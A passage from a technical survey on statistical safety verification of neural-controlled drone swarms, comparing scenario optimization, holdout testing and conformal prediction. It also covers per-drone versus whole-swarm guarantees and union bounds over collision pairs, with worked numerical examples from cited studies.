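This is the counting argument from above with an extra factor N, because s was unknown in advance.

Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak tried two kinds of non-convex set on the Duffing oscillator, a standard two-state test system that can behave chaotically. The first divides the plane into 400 cells and keeps every cell that contains a sample. With 5,000 samples, the bound was 0.078, compared with 0.168 from the simple formula with d = 400. The second adds up a few bell-shaped functions and keeps the region where the sum exceeds a threshold. With 1,000 samples and 19 support scenarios, the bound was 0.118. Only about 0.003 percent of 46,052 new samples fell outside this set, so the bound was valid but extremely loose.

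Dividing the state space into cells does not scale to a swarm, because cutting each of the 120 axes in half already produces 2¹²⁰ cells, about 10³⁶. If the drones' states vary widely, almost every mission lands in its own cell and becomes a support scenario. As s approaches N, the bound approaches 1 and becomes uninformative.

The non-convex formula can also give a weaker bound than the advance bound where both apply. With 50,764 missions, the advance bound is 1 percent, but the non-convex formula gives about 3 percent if 240 different missions touch the faces of the swarm's box. It gives less than 1 percent only if about 64 or fewer missions touch them.

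Finding the support scenarios also takes a lot of computation, since the basic method removes each sample in turn and solves the problem again. According to *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025), computing the complexity of a set of constraints typically takes time exponential in N, and the resulting bound is still conservative. When the decision variables and the uncertain variables enter the constraints separately, the analyst can avoid this search by bounding the complexity before solving the problem, as Gallo, Falsone and colleagues do in *Robust non-convex optimization with structured constraints*.

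### Comparison with a separate test set

In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) compared wait-and-judge with the holdout method, which sets aside part of the samples as a test set. They gave each method 3,000 samples in total, used β = 10⁻⁹, and built the sets from bell-shaped functions. Their quadrotor moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. It has no neural controller, and its thrust and desired angle take random values that stay constant for five seconds.

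| System | Method | Bound ε | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | Wait-and-judge, all 3,000 samples | 0.035 | about 22 minutes |
| Duffing oscillator | Holdout, 1,500 to fit and 1,500 to test | 0.018 | 10–15 seconds |
| Quadrotor | Wait-and-judge, all 3,000 samples | 0.051 | about 5.5 hours |
| Quadrotor | Holdout, 1,000 to fit and 2,000 to test | 0.019 | 35–50 seconds |

The sets were almost the same size under both methods. The holdout rows show the best of nine splits, which slightly overstates how well the method does, but an even split for the quadrotor still gave a bound of 0.026, about half the wait-and-judge bound. Extreme splits did poorly. With only ten test samples, for example, the bound was 0.874, which is the best that ten samples can give at this confidence even if none falls outside the set.

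The bounds differ because wait-and-judge uses the same samples to fit the set and to bound its error. A wait-and-judge bound of 0.035 on 3,000 samples corresponds to about 12 support scenarios. In the logarithm of the formula, the required confidence contributes 21, the choice of which 12 samples support the set contributes 76, and not knowing the number of support scenarios in advance contributes 8. The holdout bound includes only the confidence term and an allowance for any violations, because the fitted set was fixed before the test samples were drawn. The holdout method also avoids thousands of repeated optimizations and works for any set, including one produced by a neural network.

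Holding out a separate test set leaves the analyst less data for fitting. This hardly matters if a simulator can produce another 1,500 runs in seconds. With real flights, an analyst may want to use every flight for both the fit and the guarantee. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (2026) takes this approach, certifying properties of a finished design without a separate test set.

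A test set removes the number of parameters from the bound, but high dimension still makes the set harder to fit. If an analyst fits the swarm's box to 5,000 missions, the expected share of new missions that fall outside it can be as high as 240/5,001, or 4.8 percent. At that rate, about 66 of 1,375 test missions would fall outside the box, and it would correctly fail a test for a 1 percent violation rate. The analyst can fit the box to more missions, or use the second batch to scale it up instead of only testing it.

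Dietrich and colleagues (2025) also fitted a reachable tube for a linear system with two state variables. They counted a trajectory as a violation if it left the tube at any time. Of 1,500 test trajectories, 138 left the tube, a rate of 0.092 compared with the bound of 0.144. They did not run wait-and-judge for comparison because it would have required refitting the tube after removing each trajectory.

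### Uses with learned controllers

Smith and colleagues apply scenario optimization to a simulated race between two drones. One drone, steered by a neural network, tries to overtake the other, which follows a fixed control rule. The joint state has 12 dimensions. They aim to find starting states from which the network can overtake safely, so that a slower, model-based controller can take over everywhere else.

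One method simulates pairs of flights from nearby starting states, applies the same commands to both, and records the largest distance between the two flights at each time step. If the network succeeds from one state with enough margin to absorb that distance, the method treats nearby states as safe too. With ε = 0.1, β = 0.001 and one free parameter, it uses 158 pairs, although the binomial formula would require only 66. That number covers a single time step. Bounding the distance at all 30 steps of a flight together would involve 30 free parameters (d = 30), and the simple formula would then require about 740 pairs.

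During the race, the system also tests a ball of states just beyond the certified region and shrinks it until a fresh batch of flights contains no failure. The guarantee is based on the last batch alone and does not account for the earlier ones. Smith and colleagues leave certification of the whole search to future work, and state that the bounds hold under the sampling distributions, not for the states the drone meets in flight. In 500 simulated races, their system won safely more often than the alternatives they tested. This is evidence that the certified regions are useful, but the theorem does not guarantee that success rate.

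According to the 2026 comparison by Dietrich and colleagues, Lin and Bansal (2024), in another study of learned reachable tubes, used the number of observed violations to set the error rate of a conformal guarantee. This is an easy error to make, but the analyst must fix that rate before seeing the data.

*Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems* (Ghosh and Duggirala, 2021) compares fitting with testing for systems without neural networks. One example is a platoon of five vehicles with 15 state variables and two uncertain coefficients. The fitted model has 31 free parameters and uses 300 samples, so the simple formula cannot give an ε below 0.2. The alternative is to propose a set and check it with a Bayesian test, which needs 906 samples for a 99 percent threshold regardless of the number of uncertain coefficients.

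In *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) try to extend the guarantee to the training of the controller. They train teams of agents in the video game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator, with a penalty for lost agents. An episode is safe if the number of losses stays below a threshold. They suggest this could be one less than the size of the team, so a ten-drone mission could lose eight drones and still count as safe.

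They apply the discarding formula to the probability of an unsafe episode, with d equal to the number of policy parameters. They argue that ε will be very small if d is below N, but give no numerical value. By the simple formula, a network with 100,000 weights would need about 20 million episodes at ε = 0.01, even with nothing discarded. The formula also assumes a convex problem, and training a neural network is not convex, so it does not certify the networks in their experiments. Freezing the trained network and counting failures over new missions avoids both problems, because the controller then has no free parameters.

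## Conformal prediction: calibrating a predicted reachable set

Conformal prediction resizes a predicted reachable set until it covers the required share of new missions. The prediction can come from a neural network, a simplified physical model or an engineer's guess. A poor prediction produces a wide set, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

### From a prediction to a threshold

In split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, the analyst divides the missions into a training batch and a calibration batch. For the swarm of 20 drones, the procedure has four steps.

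1. Train a predictor on the training batch. It takes the starting states of all the drones and predicts their positions at each of the 600 steps.
2. Simulate m further missions for the calibration batch, and give each a nonconformity score, a single number that says how far the mission departed from its prediction. The score could be the largest distance between the predicted and actual position of any drone at any step.
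3. Sort the m scores and take the ⌈(m+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. The half-brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new mission, draw a ball of radius q around each predicted position.

The new mission stays inside the balls throughout with probability at least 1−ε. With ε = 0.01 and m = 999, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 1.2 metres, there is at least a 99 percent chance that every drone in a new mission stays within 1.2 metres of its predicted position for the whole minute.

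The proof in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues assumes only that the missions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them does not change their joint distribution. If no two of the m+1 scores (m from calibration and one from the new mission) are equal, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m+1. It lies at or below the p-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is p or lower, which happens with probability p/(m+1). Setting p = ⌈(m+1)(1−ε)⌉ makes this probability at least 1−ε and at most 1−ε + 1/(m+1), so the threshold is hardly larger than it needs to be.

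If p exceeds m, no calibration score is high enough, so the threshold is infinite. A finite threshold requires m ≥ (1−ε)/ε, which means at least 99 missions for ε = 0.01. With exactly 99, the threshold is the largest score in the batch.

The argument fails if the analyst also trains the predictor on the calibration missions. The predictor's errors would then tend to be smaller on those missions than on a new mission, so the new mission's score would no longer be equally likely to take any rank. A variant called full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data, but it requires training a new predictor for every candidate outcome, which is impractical for a neural network.

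### Average coverage and the coverage of one batch

The probability in this proof is taken over both the random calibration batch and the new mission. The guarantee therefore applies to marginal coverage, the average over all the batches the analyst might have drawn. Lindemann and colleagues checked it on a small robot-navigation example with a 95 percent target. Over 500 repetitions, each with a new calibration batch, coverage was 96.3 percent with batches of 100 and 95.7 percent with batches of 1,000.

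An operator who calibrates once and flies for a year depends on a single batch. The coverage of that batch, its calibration-conditional coverage, is itself random. If the scores have a continuous distribution, it follows a Beta distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(m+1−l, l), where l = ⌊(m+1)ε⌋

The half-brackets mean rounding down. For m = 99 and ε = 0.01, the distribution is Beta(99, 1). There is a 37 percent chance that more than 1 percent of new missions exceed the threshold, and a 5 percent chance that more than 3 percent do. With 999 missions in the batch, the chance that more than 1 percent of new missions exceed the threshold rises to 46 percent, but the chance that more than 2 percent do falls below 1 percent. A larger batch brings the coverage closer to the target but does not reliably put it above the target.

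Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* by drawing 1,000 batches of 100 simulated trajectories each. They used the standard threshold for 95 percent coverage, but 44.2 percent of the batches achieved less than that.

The remedy is to pick a higher score as the threshold. The analyst counts the missions that score above it as failures in the binomial formula from statistical model checking, and chooses the lowest threshold for which the sum is at most β. For their batches of 100, with β = 0.05, Huang and colleagues had to use the second-largest score instead of the fifth-largest, and the share of batches that fell short dropped to 3.7 percent. The higher threshold increased the volume of the final set by 27 percent, compared with 6 percent when they used 1,000 calibration trajectories and 3 percent when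 they used 5,000.

At ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the swarm needs 1,375 calibration missions for this stronger guarantee, the same number as a pass-or-fail test with no failures. Lindemann and colleagues also list two simpler corrections, which raise the quantile by a fixed formula. One comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is as inefficient here as it is for counting failures. The other is tighter for small ε but needs about 7,400 missions to give a finite threshold. There is little reason to use either, since a computer can evaluate the binomial sum almost instantly.

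### From a predictor to a reachable tube

The four steps above give a region for one mission from a known start, but a reachable tube must hold for every allowed start. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) cover all allowed starts by running a proof tool on the predictor instead of the system itself.

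They simulate trajectories and train a neural network, the surrogate, to predict a whole trajectory from its starting state. A set-propagation tool then computes a tube X̄ that contains every trajectory the surrogate can output from the allowed starts. Fresh simulations supply the calibration scores, which give a box E around zero for the surrogate's errors. The final tube is

X = X̄ ⊕ E

where ⊕ means adding every point of E to every point of X̄. A real trajectory is the surrogate's prediction plus an error. The prediction always lies in X̄, and the error lies in E with probability at least 1−ε, so the trajectory lies in X with at least that probability.

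The proof tool does not need the swarm's equations or its controller's weights, so the flight simulator can remain a black box. The analyst can also choose a surrogate that suits the tool. In later work, the same team used small networks with piecewise-linear units because existing tools can propagate sets through them accurately.

The surrogate's training objective affects the width of the tube. The usual objective, mean squared error, can be low despite a few large errors if most predictions are good, but the calibrated threshold depends on those large errors. Hashemi and colleagues therefore train the surrogate to minimise a chosen quantile of its error instead of the average.

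An operator knows the drones' starting positions before take-off, so they can skip X̄ and add E to the single trajectory the surrogate predicts from that start. This gives a much narrower region. However, the 1−ε coverage is an average over starts. The swarm might leave the region in one mission out of five from a crowded launch pad and almost never from an open one, and the average would not show the difference. Lindemann and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee coverage for every individual start without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible starts.

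### One score instead of 72,000

The swarm has 120 state variables and 600 time steps, so the tube has to cover 72,000 numbers per mission. An earlier version of the pipeline calibrated each number separately and combined the results with a union bound, by which the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. To keep that sum at 0.01, the pipeline had to limit each number's failure probability to 0.01/72,000, or one in 7.2 million. A finite threshold at that level requires about 7.2 million calibration missions, or nearly 14 years of simulated flight.

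Hashemi and colleagues replace the separate scores with their maximum. Let Rⱼ be the surrogate's error in coordinate j and αⱼ a positive weight. The score of a mission is

R = max( α₁|R₁|, α₂|R₂|, …, α₇₂₀₀₀|R₇₂₀₀₀| )

If R is at most q, every error |Rⱼ| is at most q/αⱼ, so calibrating a single number per mission bounds all the coordinates at once. The required number of missions is back to 99, however many drones and time steps there are.

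| Scores calibrated per mission | Missions for marginal coverage | Missions with confidence 1−10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| One maximum over everything | 99 | 1,375 |
| One maximum per time step (600) | 59,999 | about 1.2 million |
| One per coordinate and time step (72,000) | about 7.2 million | about 180 million |

Using the maximum error makes the tube wider, because a large error in one coordinate widens it in all the others. If the weighted errors were independent and followed the same normal distribution, an interval that holds one coordinate with 99 percent probability would extend 2.6 standard deviations to either side. A box that holds all 72,000 with the same probability would have to extend 5.3. If each position error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the box extends 0.53 metres to either side. The analyst can be sure that two drones stay at least 0.5 metres apart if their predicted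 positions always differ by at least about 1.6 metres along some axis. A tube for all starts would have to be wider still.

In practice, errors are correlated. A drone that is off course at step 300 is usually still off course at step 301, and a gust pushes several drones at once. The maximum is then smaller than it would be if the errors were independent, so the calibrated box is smaller too. A union bound doesn't tighten with correlation, because it adds the individual failure probabilities as if no two failures ever coincided.

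The weights also have a large effect. Prediction errors usually grow during a flight, so without weights, errors in the last few seconds would determine the maximum, and the tube would be as wide just after take-off as at the end. When Huang and colleagues gave one state variable 20 times as much noise as the others, leaving out the weights made the final set's volume 554 times as large. Hashemi and colleagues learn the weights while training the surrogate, and Huang and colleagues take them from the spread of the errors on the training trajectories. Either way, the analyst must fix them before calibration.

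### Tilted boxes and longer flights

Even with good weights, the box is centred on zero error and its edges are parallel to the coordinate axes. If the surrogate tends to predict positions slightly too far north, the box has to widen in both directions to cover errors that are mostly in one direction. If two errors rise and fall together, the box includes combinations of them that never occur.

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, address both problems with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They compute the average error and the principal directions from the training trajectories, then center the box on the average and align its edges with those directions. They then take the maximum score in the new coordinates and calibrate it on fresh runs.

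For a swarm, tilted boxes could capture neighbours that drift together in a gust. The joint ellipsoid in scenario optimization could do this too, but its many free parameters raised the number of missions needed. The shape of the tilted boxes comes from the training batch, so calibration still needs only 1,375 missions. If the training batch is too small to estimate the directions well, the tube would be wider but still valid.

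PCA-DDReach also divides the flight into segments and trains a small network to predict each one directly from the starting state. No network takes another's output as input, so errors don't accumulate from one segment to the next.

| System | State variables | Time steps covered | Target coverage | Calibration runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering quadcopter | 12 | 100 | 99.99% | 20,000 |
| Quadcopter flying to a sequence of goals | 12 | 4,501 | 99.99% | 20,000 |
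| Vehicle powertrain | 27 | 4,000 | 95% | 10,000 |

For the second quadcopter test, a union bound over the 54,012 coordinates would have required about 540 million runs. Training took about half a minute per network, and propagating the set of initial states took 0.03 seconds per time step. The powertrain test allowed for a difference of τ = 0.04 between the simulator and reality.

The 99.99 percent figure is marginal, meaning that it is an average over possible calibration sets. With 20,000 calibration runs, the threshold is the second-largest score, and the resulting tube has about a 41 percent chance of having true coverage below 99.99 percent. At confidence 1−10⁻⁶, the guaranteed coverage of the same tube is about 99.92 percent, which allows eight times as many failures.

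The proof tool could become the bottleneck for a large swarm. The exact propagation method did not scale to the powertrain's large, high-dimensional set of starting states, so the team used a faster method that gives looser tubes. The surrogate for the 20 drones would have 120 inputs, but propagating sets through it would still be easier than propagating them through the swarm's own controller for 600 steps, because each small network needs only one pass.

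### Calibrating the error of a simple model

Huang and colleagues use a much simpler predictor, a linear model fitted by least squares. The model starts from the true initial state, applies the recorded control inputs and predicts the rest of the trajectory. The score is the largest prediction error along the trajectory, measured in standard deviations. They compute the reachable set by propagating all allowed initial states and inputs through the model and adding the calibrated error.

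The tests used a linear system with five state variables and a nonlinear one with two, each over five time steps. With 100 training and 100 calibration trajectories, the sets for the linear system contained essentially all of the 10,000 test trajectories, against a target of 95 percent. About 98 percent had a score below the threshold. The other 2 percent still fell inside because the set allows for the worst start, inputs and error all occurring at once, which rarely happens.

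Huang and colleagues compared these sets with sound ones from a method that received the true noise bound. The sound sets were on average 2.6 times as large for one type of noise and 47 million times as large for another, where their uncertainty multiplied at each step. Covering every possible noise sequence gives the sound sets a stronger guarantee, but a set millions of times larger is of little use for planning a flight.

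Scoring the model's error instead of the state also made the sets less sensitive to how the system was driven. In one test, new starting states and inputs pushed the trajectories towards the edge of the allowed region. The sets still covered nearly all of the trajectories, while simple boxes calibrated directly on the states covered only 11.3 percent. The boxes had about a sixth of the sets' volume.

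This robustness would make a drone swarm's reachable sets very large on a long mission. The method lets the control inputs take any value in their permitted range at every step, so it doesn't account for the neural controller steering the drones apart. Over the five steps in the tests, which last a quarter of a second for the linear system, the inputs can't move the state very far. Over a 60-second mission, 20 drones that may accelerate in any direction could be almost anywhere, and their sets would soon overlap. The surrogate network of Hashemi and colleagues avoids this problem because it learns the behaviour of the closed loop, including the controller.

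### Training a controller that is easier to certify

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use conformal error bounds in training the controller. They train a neural model of the system and a neural controller together. Training rewards the controller for performing its task and penalizes it if the predicted states, widened by an estimated error bound, come close to violating a safety limit. After training, they calibrate the final error bounds on 1,000 new trajectories. They then compute the widened sets from each of 2,000 further starting states and count how many of these states have sets that avoid all unsafe states.

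They tested seven tasks, including two- and three-dimensional quadrotor control and a simulated car with 72 state variables. On the cart-pole task, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, none of the five alternative methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while theirs remained safe with high probability for at least 50. Two alternatives did as well on the quadrotors, but only because their controllers had learned to keep the drone almost still, which earned almost no reward, so a safety guarantee should always come with a measure of whether the mission succeeds.

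Ma and colleagues also compared a maximum score over the whole trajectory with a union bound over time steps. The results were nearly the same in most tasks, and the union bound did better in the two-dimensional quadrotor task. They explain that the error bounds were similar at all time steps, so optimising the weights in the maximum score brought little benefit. The union bound was also practical because there were only 50 steps. Spreading their allowed 10 percent failure rate over those steps leaves 0.2 percent per step, which needs only 499 calibration runs. A union bound over the swarm's 72,000 coordinates would be far harder to calibrate.

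The certified probabilities are modest because the theorem multiplies three allowances, for calibration error, for the finite number of test starts and for confidence. Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the bound cannot exceed about 83 percent, whereas 1,000 simulated runs without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that at least 99.7 percent of runs are safe. However, counting failures gives a training algorithm no signal for improving the controller, and it doesn't identify the risky starts.

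The theorem also assumes coverage for every fixed starting state, which ordinary conformal calibration does not provide. This gap seems easy to repair by adding the allowances instead of multiplying, which requires only average coverage. Subtracting 10, 3 and 5 percentage points from 100 leaves 82 percent.

### Relation to scenario discarding and the holdout method

With one score per mission, conformal prediction, scenario discarding and the holdout method all use the same sorted list of scores. The holdout method counts the scores beyond a fixed boundary, while conformal prediction adjusts the boundary to match a fixed error rate ε. Scenario discarding removes the k largest of the m scores and scales the set to the largest remaining score, which equals the conformal threshold if m−k = ⌈(m+1)(1−ε)⌉.

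In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2024) proved that conformal prediction reduces to scenario discarding. Dietrich and colleagues extended the comparison to two-layer guarantees.

In Dietrich and colleagues' experiment with scaled ellipses, conformal prediction and scenario discarding gave almost identical sets for the larger sample. With 1,047 samples, conformal prediction reduced the ellipse's area by 3.2, far more than scenario discarding did, but its guarantee was weaker. The researchers had chosen this sample size to keep the coverage within five percentage points of 95 percent, so at β = 10⁻⁹ the conformal set was guaranteed to cover only about 90 percent of new states, compared with 95 percent for the scenario set.

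They also compared conformal prediction with the holdout method, averaging over 50 trials at the same confidence. The two methods produced sets of nearly the same area but different bounds on the failure probability.

| Samples | Holdout bound | Conformal bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 |

The conformal bound is higher because Dietrich and colleagues let the data determine the error rate. They counted the violations in the holdout test and used that count to set the conformal threshold. A conformal guarantee holds for an error rate fixed beforehand, so a rate that depends on the count needs a guarantee for every possible count. With K samples there are K+1 possible counts, and each gets a share β/(K+1) of the permitted risk. The holdout method doesn't have to divide the risk because its set has one fixed failure probability, and its bound is wrong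 only if the number of violations is unusually low for that probability.

Lin and Bansal had skipped this correction. They studied three vehicles that move at constant speed in a plane and can only steer, with nine state variables in total. A neural network estimates the backward reachable tube, the set of starting states from which a collision is unavoidable. Everything outside the tube should be safe, and Lin and Bansal tested this by simulating from randomly chosen states. In one test, they found 731 failures in 3,684,118 samples. In their conformal proof, they set the error rate to (k+1)/(N+1), where k is the observed number of failures and N is the number of samples. Dietrich and colleagues call this step incorrect.

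The mistake makes little difference to the numbers. Lin and Bansal's final formula is binomial, and the holdout argument justifies it for any safe set fixed before sampling. With their β of 10⁻¹⁶, 731 failures give an upper bound of about 0.027 percent on the unsafe share. Dividing β among all the possible counts would raise this to about 0.028 percent. Searching many candidate sets with the same samples would need a further correction, but with β this small, a million candidates would leave a total risk of only 10⁻¹⁰.

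An earlier method could certify a region as safe only if no sample in it failed. Lin and Bansal allowed some failures and lowered the certified safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 percent, which increased the volume of the safe region by 45 percent. For a simulated rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, no region reached their target of 99.99 percent until they retrained the network on simulated outcomes.

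Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method for a set that is already good, and scenario optimization when the analyst wants to fit and certify a set together. They see conformal prediction as a way to repair a poor prediction. When the guarantee must carry a stated confidence, however, they suggest repairing the prediction by scenario discarding with one scale factor, because this needs fewer samples. That advantage disappears if the analyst chooses the conformal threshold from the binomial sum, as Huang and colleagues do. The two procedures then discard the same number of missions and give the same bound for any sample size.

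## Guarantees for one drone and guarantees for the whole swarm

The guarantees so far apply to whole missions, but many published results are for single drones, for example that 99 percent of drones arrived without a collision. Such a figure does not necessarily rest on more data than a per-mission figure, even though each mission in the running example has 20 drones. It also does not necessarily mean that 99 percent of missions are safe.

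### Why 100 missions give 100 observations

Drones in one mission share wind conditions and a starting layout, and they react to one another. They also share a neural network, so they tend to make the same mistake at the same moment. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), racing agents trained without awareness of opponents all chose the same line, and with four agents in a race, the probability of a collision at the first gate was 85 percent.

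Suppose an analyst flies 100 missions, sees no failures among the 2,000 drones, and enters N = 2,000 in the binomial formula. With β = 10⁻⁶, this gives an upper bound of 0.69 percent on a drone's failure probability. But if the drones in a mission always fail together, the analyst has run only 100 independent trials. A swarm with a true failure probability just above 0.69 percent would pass all 100 about half the time, so the risk of a false bound is about 50 percent instead of one in a million. Using N = 100 gives a bound of 12.9 percent, which is valid however the drones depend on one another.

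Pooling drones from different missions also affects conformal prediction. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses the example of pupils sampled from several classrooms. Pupils in the same classroom may resemble one another, so their scores are not exchangeable with those of pupils elsewhere, even if the classrooms are exchangeable. Drones in the same mission are like pupils in the same classroom.

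The method gives each of the K calibration groups a total weight of 1/(K+1), split equally among its members, and assigns the remaining 1/(K+1) to an infinite score that stands for the new group. If the groups are 100 missions of 20 drones each, every drone's score weighs 1/2,020. For 99 percent coverage, the threshold must be the largest of the 2,000 scores. Ordinary split conformal prediction treats the scores as exchangeable and takes the 1,981st smallest. Under the weighted rule, that threshold guarantees only 98.07 percent coverage, which almost doubles the permitted failure rate.

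A simpler valid method is to pick one drone at random from each mission and calibrate on those 100 scores. Both methods support a claim about one randomly chosen drone in a new mission, averaged over calibration sets. Neither estimates how often all 20 drones are safe.

### Three different claims

An analyst might claim that a randomly chosen drone is safe, that every drone is safe, or that at least k of the drones are safe. A 1 percent failure rate per drone is compatible with very different results for the swarm:

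- If all 20 drones always fail together, 1 percent of missions contain a failure.
- If they fail independently, the share is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2 percent.
- If no two ever fail in the same mission, it is 20 percent.

For collisions between drones, the maximum is 10 percent, because each collision involves at least two of them.

*Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (2025) reports a "safety rate", the proportion of agents that avoid all collisions. The policies were trained with 8 agents and tested with up to 1,024. With 1,024 agents, a safety rate of 99 percent would mean that about ten agents collide per run on average, so every run could contain a collision.

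Separate guarantees for each agent have the same limitation. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring for Collective Adaptive Systems*, Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi predict whether each station in a bike-sharing network will soon be full or empty. They calibrate a separate 95 percent prediction region for each station, and in their tests coverage averaged over the stations was close to 95 percent. For their largest network, with seven stations, these guarantees ensure only that all seven regions contain the true outcome at least 65 percent of the time.

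A guarantee that at least k drones stay safe suits tasks that can tolerate some losses, such as a search by 20 drones that still succeeds with 19. If each drone has a 1 percent chance of failure, the swarm averages 0.2 failures per mission, so two or more drones can fail in at most 10 percent of missions. At least 19 drones are then safe in at least 90 percent of missions, while all 20 are guaranteed to be safe in only 80 percent.

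### Combining the drones' scores

To support a claim about the swarm directly, the analyst combines the drones' scores into one score per mission. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, do this with an order statistic, a value picked by its rank in a sorted list. For the 20 drones, let

S₍₁₎ ≤ S₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ S₍₂₀₎

be the sorted scores from one mission, each the largest distance between a drone's predicted and actual positions. The mission-level score is S₍ₖ₎. If it is at most q, at least k drones stayed within q of their predictions. The other drones may have strayed any distance, and they need not be the same ones in every mission.

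The analyst then calibrates q on the mission-level scores as before. With 99 percent coverage, the choice of score determines the claim:

| Score for each mission | Claim for 99 percent of new missions | Implied coverage for a randomly chosen drone |
|---|---|---|
| Largest, S₍₂₀₎ | Every drone stays within q | at least 99% |
| Second-largest, S₍₁₉₎ | At least 19 drones stay within q | at least 94.05% |
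| Third-largest, S₍₁₈₎ | At least 18 drones stay within q | at least 89.1% |
| Score of one drone picked at random | No claim about the whole swarm | at least 99% |

The last column comes from a formula by Cherenson and Panagou, which multiplies the mission-level coverage by k/20. A smaller k usually gives a smaller q, because one badly placed drone no longer determines the mission's score. The required number of missions stays at 1,375 for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶.

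The analyst must choose k before calibration. An analyst who tries all 20 values and reports the most convenient one has to divide β among them, which raises the number of missions required to 1,673. Tolerating one failed drone makes no difference for collisions, because a collision always involves two drones.

### Adding up the risk over pairs

The 20 drones form 190 pairs, and the swarm has a collision if any pair does. By the union bound,

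P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide), summed over all pairs

The total stays within 1 percent only if the average pair collides in at most 0.0053 percent of missions, or about one in 19,000. The union bound is exact if no two pairs ever collide in the same mission. Otherwise it overcounts. For example, a mission in which three drones all hit one another counts three times.

Certifying the 1 percent bound pair by pair, with β also divided among the 190 pairs, takes about 362,000 failure-free missions. Counting whole missions directly takes only 1,375. Since no pair collides in any of the 362,000 missions, counting them as whole missions would give a bound of 0.004 percent.

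The pairwise sum is useful when the analyst can calculate a pair's risk without simulating the whole swarm. In *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026), two agents collide only if they breach a safety margin and their backup manoeuvre then fails. The group's collision probability is at most the backup's failure probability multiplied by the sum of the breach probabilities over all pairs. Twenty drones form 190 pairs, so if each pair's breach probability and the backup's failure probability were both 1 percent, the bound would be 1.9 percent.

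In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) use the pairwise sum because a joint model of all the agents is too large to check. Their simulated drones move on a 20 × 20 grid, exchange learned messages and collide if they enter the same cell. Farooq and Iqbal train decision trees to imitate the neural networks and translate the trees into a model for PRISM. They then check two drones at a time, replacing the rest with a statistical model estimated from 1,000 simulated runs.

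For three agents, where Farooq and Iqbal could also check the joint model, the pairwise sum was 0.12 percent and the direct result 0.10 percent. For seven agents, the sum was 0.41 percent, compared with 0.38 percent in simulation. The union bound was therefore only slightly conservative in these tests, probably because collisions were rare and seldom coincided. The sum still grows with the number of pairs. Farooq and Iqbal calculate that ten agents, at about 0.03 percent for each of 45 pairs, would reach 1.35 percent, above their limit of 1 percent. At the same risk per pair, 20 agents would reach 5.7 percent.

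These sums are also weaker than a proven bound. The union bound is valid only if the pairwise probabilities are correct, and here they depend on estimated neighbour behaviour and on trees that disagree with the networks about 2 percent of the time. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their bounds are provably conservative. Adding their worst-case calibration error for seven agents, 1.68 percentage points, to the 0.41 percent gives 2.09 percent, although they state that the total would still be well below 1 percent. The results also assume uniformly random starting positions, and the method needs further decomposition beyond seven or eight agents.

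### Scoring the smallest separation

Scenario optimization can directly bound the closest approach between any two drones over all 190 pairs and 600 time steps at once, so this guarantee needs no union bound.

If the analyst also has predicted flight paths, a related score can tighten the reachable tube. Suppose calibration shows that every drone stays within 1.2 metres of its predicted position. Two drones could each move 1.2 metres towards the other, so their predicted separation must be at least 2.9 metres to rule out a collision. The analyst can instead score each mission by the largest drop in any pair's separation below its predicted value. If a gust pushes two neighbours a metre in the same direction, both drones have large position errors, but their separation barely changes. The calibrated allowance for separation is never more than the 2.4 metres needed when using position errors,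 and it can be much less.

Margapuri, Kazanjian and Kosaraju (2025), in *Hybrid Safety Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using ψ-Weighted CBFs and PAC Guarantees*, score each simulated run by its smallest safety margin across all pairs of agents and all time steps. The margin depends on the agents' relative control commands as well as the distance between them. A run counts as a violation if its score, scaled to between 0 and 1, falls below 0.1. They tested two and three agents over 50 time steps, with 100 groups of 50 runs at each of three noise levels. Their 90 percent confidence upper bound on the violation probability is the observed rate plus an allowance for sampling error.

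The average violation rate across the tests ranged from 2.8 to 10.2 percent, and the average allowance from 15.0 to 16.2 percentage points. For three agents at the highest noise level, the two add up to an upper bound of about 26 percent. The exact binomial formula would give 17.8 percent for five violations in 50 runs. Combining all 5,000 runs would lower the bound to about 10.8 percent. The runs can be combined because they are independent, unlike the drones within a mission.

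Margapuri and colleagues report that their bound held in 93 to 100 percent of the groups. But their table appears to compare each group's observed rate with the allowance alone, while the theorem's bound is the observed rate plus the allowance, so these percentages do not test the theorem. The scores are also not strictly independent, because each is scaled by the largest margin seen in any run. Using the distance in metres avoids this.

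### When the swarm grows, shrinks or mixes types

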